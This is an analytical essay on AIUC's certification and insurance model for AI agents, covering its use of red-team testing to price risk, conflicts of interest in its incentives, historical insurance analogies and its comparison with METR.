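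It is unclear whether AIUC is independent enough of the companies it tests. According to Schellman, an audit firm accredited by AIUC, AIUC helps the client fix gaps and then tests the product, and Schellman then audits the evidence. Schellman acts only as an assessor, whereas AIUC is both adviser and tester. Dattani said that AIUC's smallest client had two or three employees when they began, and needed hands-on help to install safeguards and fix the problems found in testing. This help presumably made the product safer, but it also meant that AIUC was testing safeguards it had helped to build.

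Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises further doubts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product, tools and data the certificate covers. A valid certificate could therefore cover something other than what the buyer plans to use. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and AIUC accredits the auditors itself, without oversight from an outside body.

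According to Pedowitz Group's summary, Dattani responds to the worry that the standard could weaken by saying that about 250 security and risk leaders review every change and that AIUC publishes a log of the changes. Outsiders can then see whether the wording gets weaker, but not whether a tester applies it leniently to a client.

Kvist said that much of the standard is about disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks. Even with the certificate, the buyer must decide what result is good enough.

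### Test results in place of loss records

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. Dattani thinks AI changes too quickly for that, since the historical data would describe systems from before large language models. Insurers also never see many losses, because companies write off the small ones.

His substitute is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They attack the agent many times and record how often and in what way it fails. Insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can price each kind of failure and feed the results into their usual models. Dattani also suggested agreeing on some payments in advance, so that if an agent failed in a defined way, the insurer would pay, say, $1 million without waiting for a court.

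Cristian Trout, a researcher at AIUC, defends the same idea in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Insurers also had no loss data when commercial nuclear power was new, but testers can cheaply push an AI system to failure to get some, which nobody could do with a working reactor.

But an agent's failure rate under test attacks doesn't show how often it will cause losses in use. If an agent gives in to a quarter of the testers' attacks, the insurer still needs to know how many real attackers will try and how much each successful attack will cost. It also needs to know whether one trick would work on every agent built on the same underlying model, because then many clients would claim at once.

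Kvist said that agents sometimes fail 25% of certain attacks in the first round, and that this rate often drops by 90% after repairs. This is decent evidence that the repairs work against the attacks AIUC tried. Labenz asked about attacks it had not tried, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others. He said that human attackers in the paper who could adapt got past every defence. Kvist replied that enough effort can breach any system. He said that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter, and that when to stop testing is a judgement that depends on what customers will pay for.

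Dattani added that clients, academic researchers and corporate security chiefs report new risks and safeguards to AIUC. These reports help, but someone who finds a new attack just after a quarterly test may have almost three months to use it. Trout accepts that the pace of change is a problem. He hopes AI insurers will copy cyber insurers, who used to rely on yearly questionnaires and now scan their clients' systems continuously.

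Test results probably give insurers a better first price than a guess would, but insurers will need real claims to correct it. As one example, according to Pedowitz Group's summary, Dattani himself cites Uber, whose first insurers lost money until they had enough data.

### Whether a share of the profit makes a certifier strict

Dattani argued that insurers want accurate checks because nobody buys their policies if they demand pointless safeguards, and they pay for the failures if they accept weak ones.

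Labenz blamed the inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis on rating agencies competing for bond issuers' fees. AIUC also charges its clients. Labenz guessed that its annual prices ranged from five figures to six, and Kvist said that was "broadly correct".

Kvist replied that Moody's, one of the agencies, had nothing at stake financially except trust, while AIUC would lose money on bad risks. Dattani explained that the insurers' payments to AIUC would depend on their profit from the policies, so after large losses "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less".

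Whether this is enough depends on the amounts involved. In an invented example, a certifier charges each vendor $100,000 a year. It also receives a quarter of an insurer's profit on the vendors it certifies, and nothing in a year when the insurer makes a loss. Its existing clients bring the insurer $2 million in profit, so the commission is $500,000. A new vendor that deserves to fail applies for certification. It would pay $200,000 a year for insurance.

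Suppose the vendor's agent makes many small mistakes, and the resulting claims cost the insurer $1 million a year. If the certifier passes the agent, the insurer's profit falls to $1.2 million and the certifier's commission falls to $300,000. The certifier gains an extra $100,000 fee but loses $200,000 in commission, so it should be strict.

If the agent instead has a one-in-five chance each year of causing a single $5 million claim, and otherwise causes none, the average annual loss is still $1 million. The commission rises to $550,000 in a year without a claim and falls to zero in a year with one, for an average of $440,000. With its fee, the certifier can expect $540,000, or $40,000 more than if it had turned the vendor away. It now gains by being lenient, because the insurer bears most of the loss in a bad year.

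A contract that deducted one year's losses from later commissions would remove much of this temptation. In the interview, Dattani did not give a commission rate or say how losses in one year would affect commissions in the next. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and it would go out of business. That is a serious deterrent, but it relies on reputation, which was also supposed to restrain Moody's.

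The incentive disappears when a vendor buys a certificate without insurance. In the example, the certifier would gain the full $100,000 by passing a bad product. Dattani expects such clients. He said that nearly every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but that lower-risk uses may not need insurance.

Insurers also care about their own losses, which are not the same as the harm done. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are sceptical of relying on insurers for safety. Trout quotes them as doubting that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. He concedes part of the point. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers kept investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The client then learned less about preventing the next attack.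 Trout thinks only legislation can fix this, through transparency rules and clearer liability.

### Losses too large to insure

Kvist said that nobody yet knows whether a few disasters will account for most of the harm that AI does. He took nuclear power as his model. American nuclear plant operators must buy insurance, and the government covers damage above a cap, which he put at $15 billion. This gives insurers a reason to inspect the plants, even though they could not pay for the worst accident. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a similar federal backstop for AI.

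Trout adds that in the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one every 20,000 years. So insurers can sometimes judge a rare risk well with very little data, although reactors change much more slowly than AI models do.

Dattani accepts that some systems will be uninsurable. He told Pedowitz Group's interviewer that even a 99% pass rate may be too low for an agent that handles sensitive health data or critical infrastructure. He considers the lack of insurance acceptable if the seller discloses the risk and the buyer knowingly takes it on. That is reasonable when the buyer bears the damage, but it doesn't help people outside the deal, such as the victims of a biological attack planned with an AI system. METR's tests mostly concern harms on that scale.

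For these risks, Trout would go further than certificates and ordinary insurance policies. He proposes that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so that each company would have a financial reason to watch the others. He thinks the government could make insurance compulsory if they refused.

### The historical examples

Dattani and Kvist rely heavily on historical examples. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion article they wrote with Trout, begins with the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. They use it to argue that an insurer can improve safety before a government does. In the podcast Kvist said that the city grew tenfold in a decade, but in the article this growth takes the whole century, which is far more plausible.

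According to Pedowitz Group's summary, Dattani cited a 20% discount that the car insurer Progressive gave in the 1950s to drivers with seatbelts and airbags. The discount could have covered seatbelts but not airbags, because carmakers did not sell cars with airbags until the 1970s. The summary is a paraphrase, so the mistake may not be Dattani's.

A better example in the article is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers set up in 1959, nearly a decade before federal action on car safety. It later lobbied for airbags. The article says the institute's work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the institute existed for only the last four decades of that century, and better roads and medical care also saved lives, so its share of the credit is hard to work out.

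The airbag campaign also shows insurers asking for regulation. Trout gives a similar account of workplace injuries. After American states made employers liable for them in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. In both cases insurers did useful work, but a law made it much more effective. There is less historical support for the idea that markets can do most of this alone.

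### How AIUC's audits differ from METR's work

| | METR | AIUC |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | What a model can do and, more recently, a company's case that its models are safe | One AI agent and the safeguards around it |
| Access | Agreed with each company, usually for one exercise | Code, internal policies and the working product, under a one-year contract |
| Who pays | Donors, with free tokens from AI companies | The company that wants the certificate, plus insurers |
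| Who sees the result | The public, sometimes with redactions | Buyers who ask the vendor for the report |
| What follows from it | Nothing automatic | The vendor gets a certificate or does not |

Unlike METR's early evaluations, AIUC's have formal weight in a company's decision, because a vendor that fails gets no certificate and may lose a sale. The vendor also commits to repeated tests for a year, after which it can leave.

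However, the public learns less, because the report is written for customers. It runs to 100 pages, according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to a podcast with Dattani and a Schellman auditor. AIUC also depends on its clients for income, a dependence METR has worked to avoid.

AIUC and METR mostly look for different things. AIUC might test whether a support agent invents refund policies, while METR tests whether a model could automate AI research. AIUC-1 does include some checks for wider harm, such as whether a product would help people carry out much larger cyberattacks. Kvist said these checks were the most controversial part of the standard, because the companies buying agents don't worry much about such harm.

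### Foundation models and SB 813

Dattani thinks the same approach could work for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build agents on. Developers such as OpenAI already have policies on what safety tests they will run and what safeguards they will use, and an auditor could check that they follow these policies. Dattani also wants a separate standard for data centres. AIUC began with agents partly because the companies that build them are often too small to make large financial promises to their customers.

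That reason suggests the approach will be weaker for the largest developers. Trout notes that companies such as Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. These companies don't need AIUC's help to make a promise believable. When a developer uses its own unreleased model, there is also no customer who could demand a certificate before staff began using it. METR had warned about this period of internal use in January 2025. Dattani's proposal could still make a developer's public commitments easier to trust, but a law or a very determined insurer would probably have to extend it to internal use.

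Labenz asked Dattani about SB 813, a California bill that has since failed. It would have let AI developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state. Dattani liked the idea of a market for outside checks, but he objected that the bill did not "force the companies who are creating the risk to own it". He opposed safe harbours that gave companies too much protection from liability.

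This fits the rest of his argument, because a company that cannot be sued has little reason to pay for safety or insurance. It also suits AIUC, which would sell fewer policies to companies with legal protection.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds another fault in SB 813 and similar plans: developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has capital at stake. Dattani would agree that assessors should have capital at stake, but the criticism that developers pay their certifiers also applies to AIUC.

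### AIUC in late 2026

In February 2026 Kvist announced an AIUC policy covering ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, against data leaks and financial losses from invented answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Traditional insurers backed the policy. Besides Schellman, the British standards body BSI now audits clients' policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. By September AIUC had raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a short commentary by a business adviser.

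The industry is still divided. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, found that start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate at the launch. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* covers a report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that called AI risks "largely unpriced". Dattani told reporters that legal liability had held back the use of AI at larger companies. Some people in insurance thought the warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

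Competitors have also entered the market. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that also deals with the risks of AI agents, launched in October with $10 million (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). In November the insurance firm Cowbell began selling small and medium-sized businesses a separate policy for AI agents (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026), while exclusions for AI spread through standard policies. More competition should make cover cheaper and easier to find, but it could also tempt certifiers to be lenient, as Labenz said of the rating agencies.
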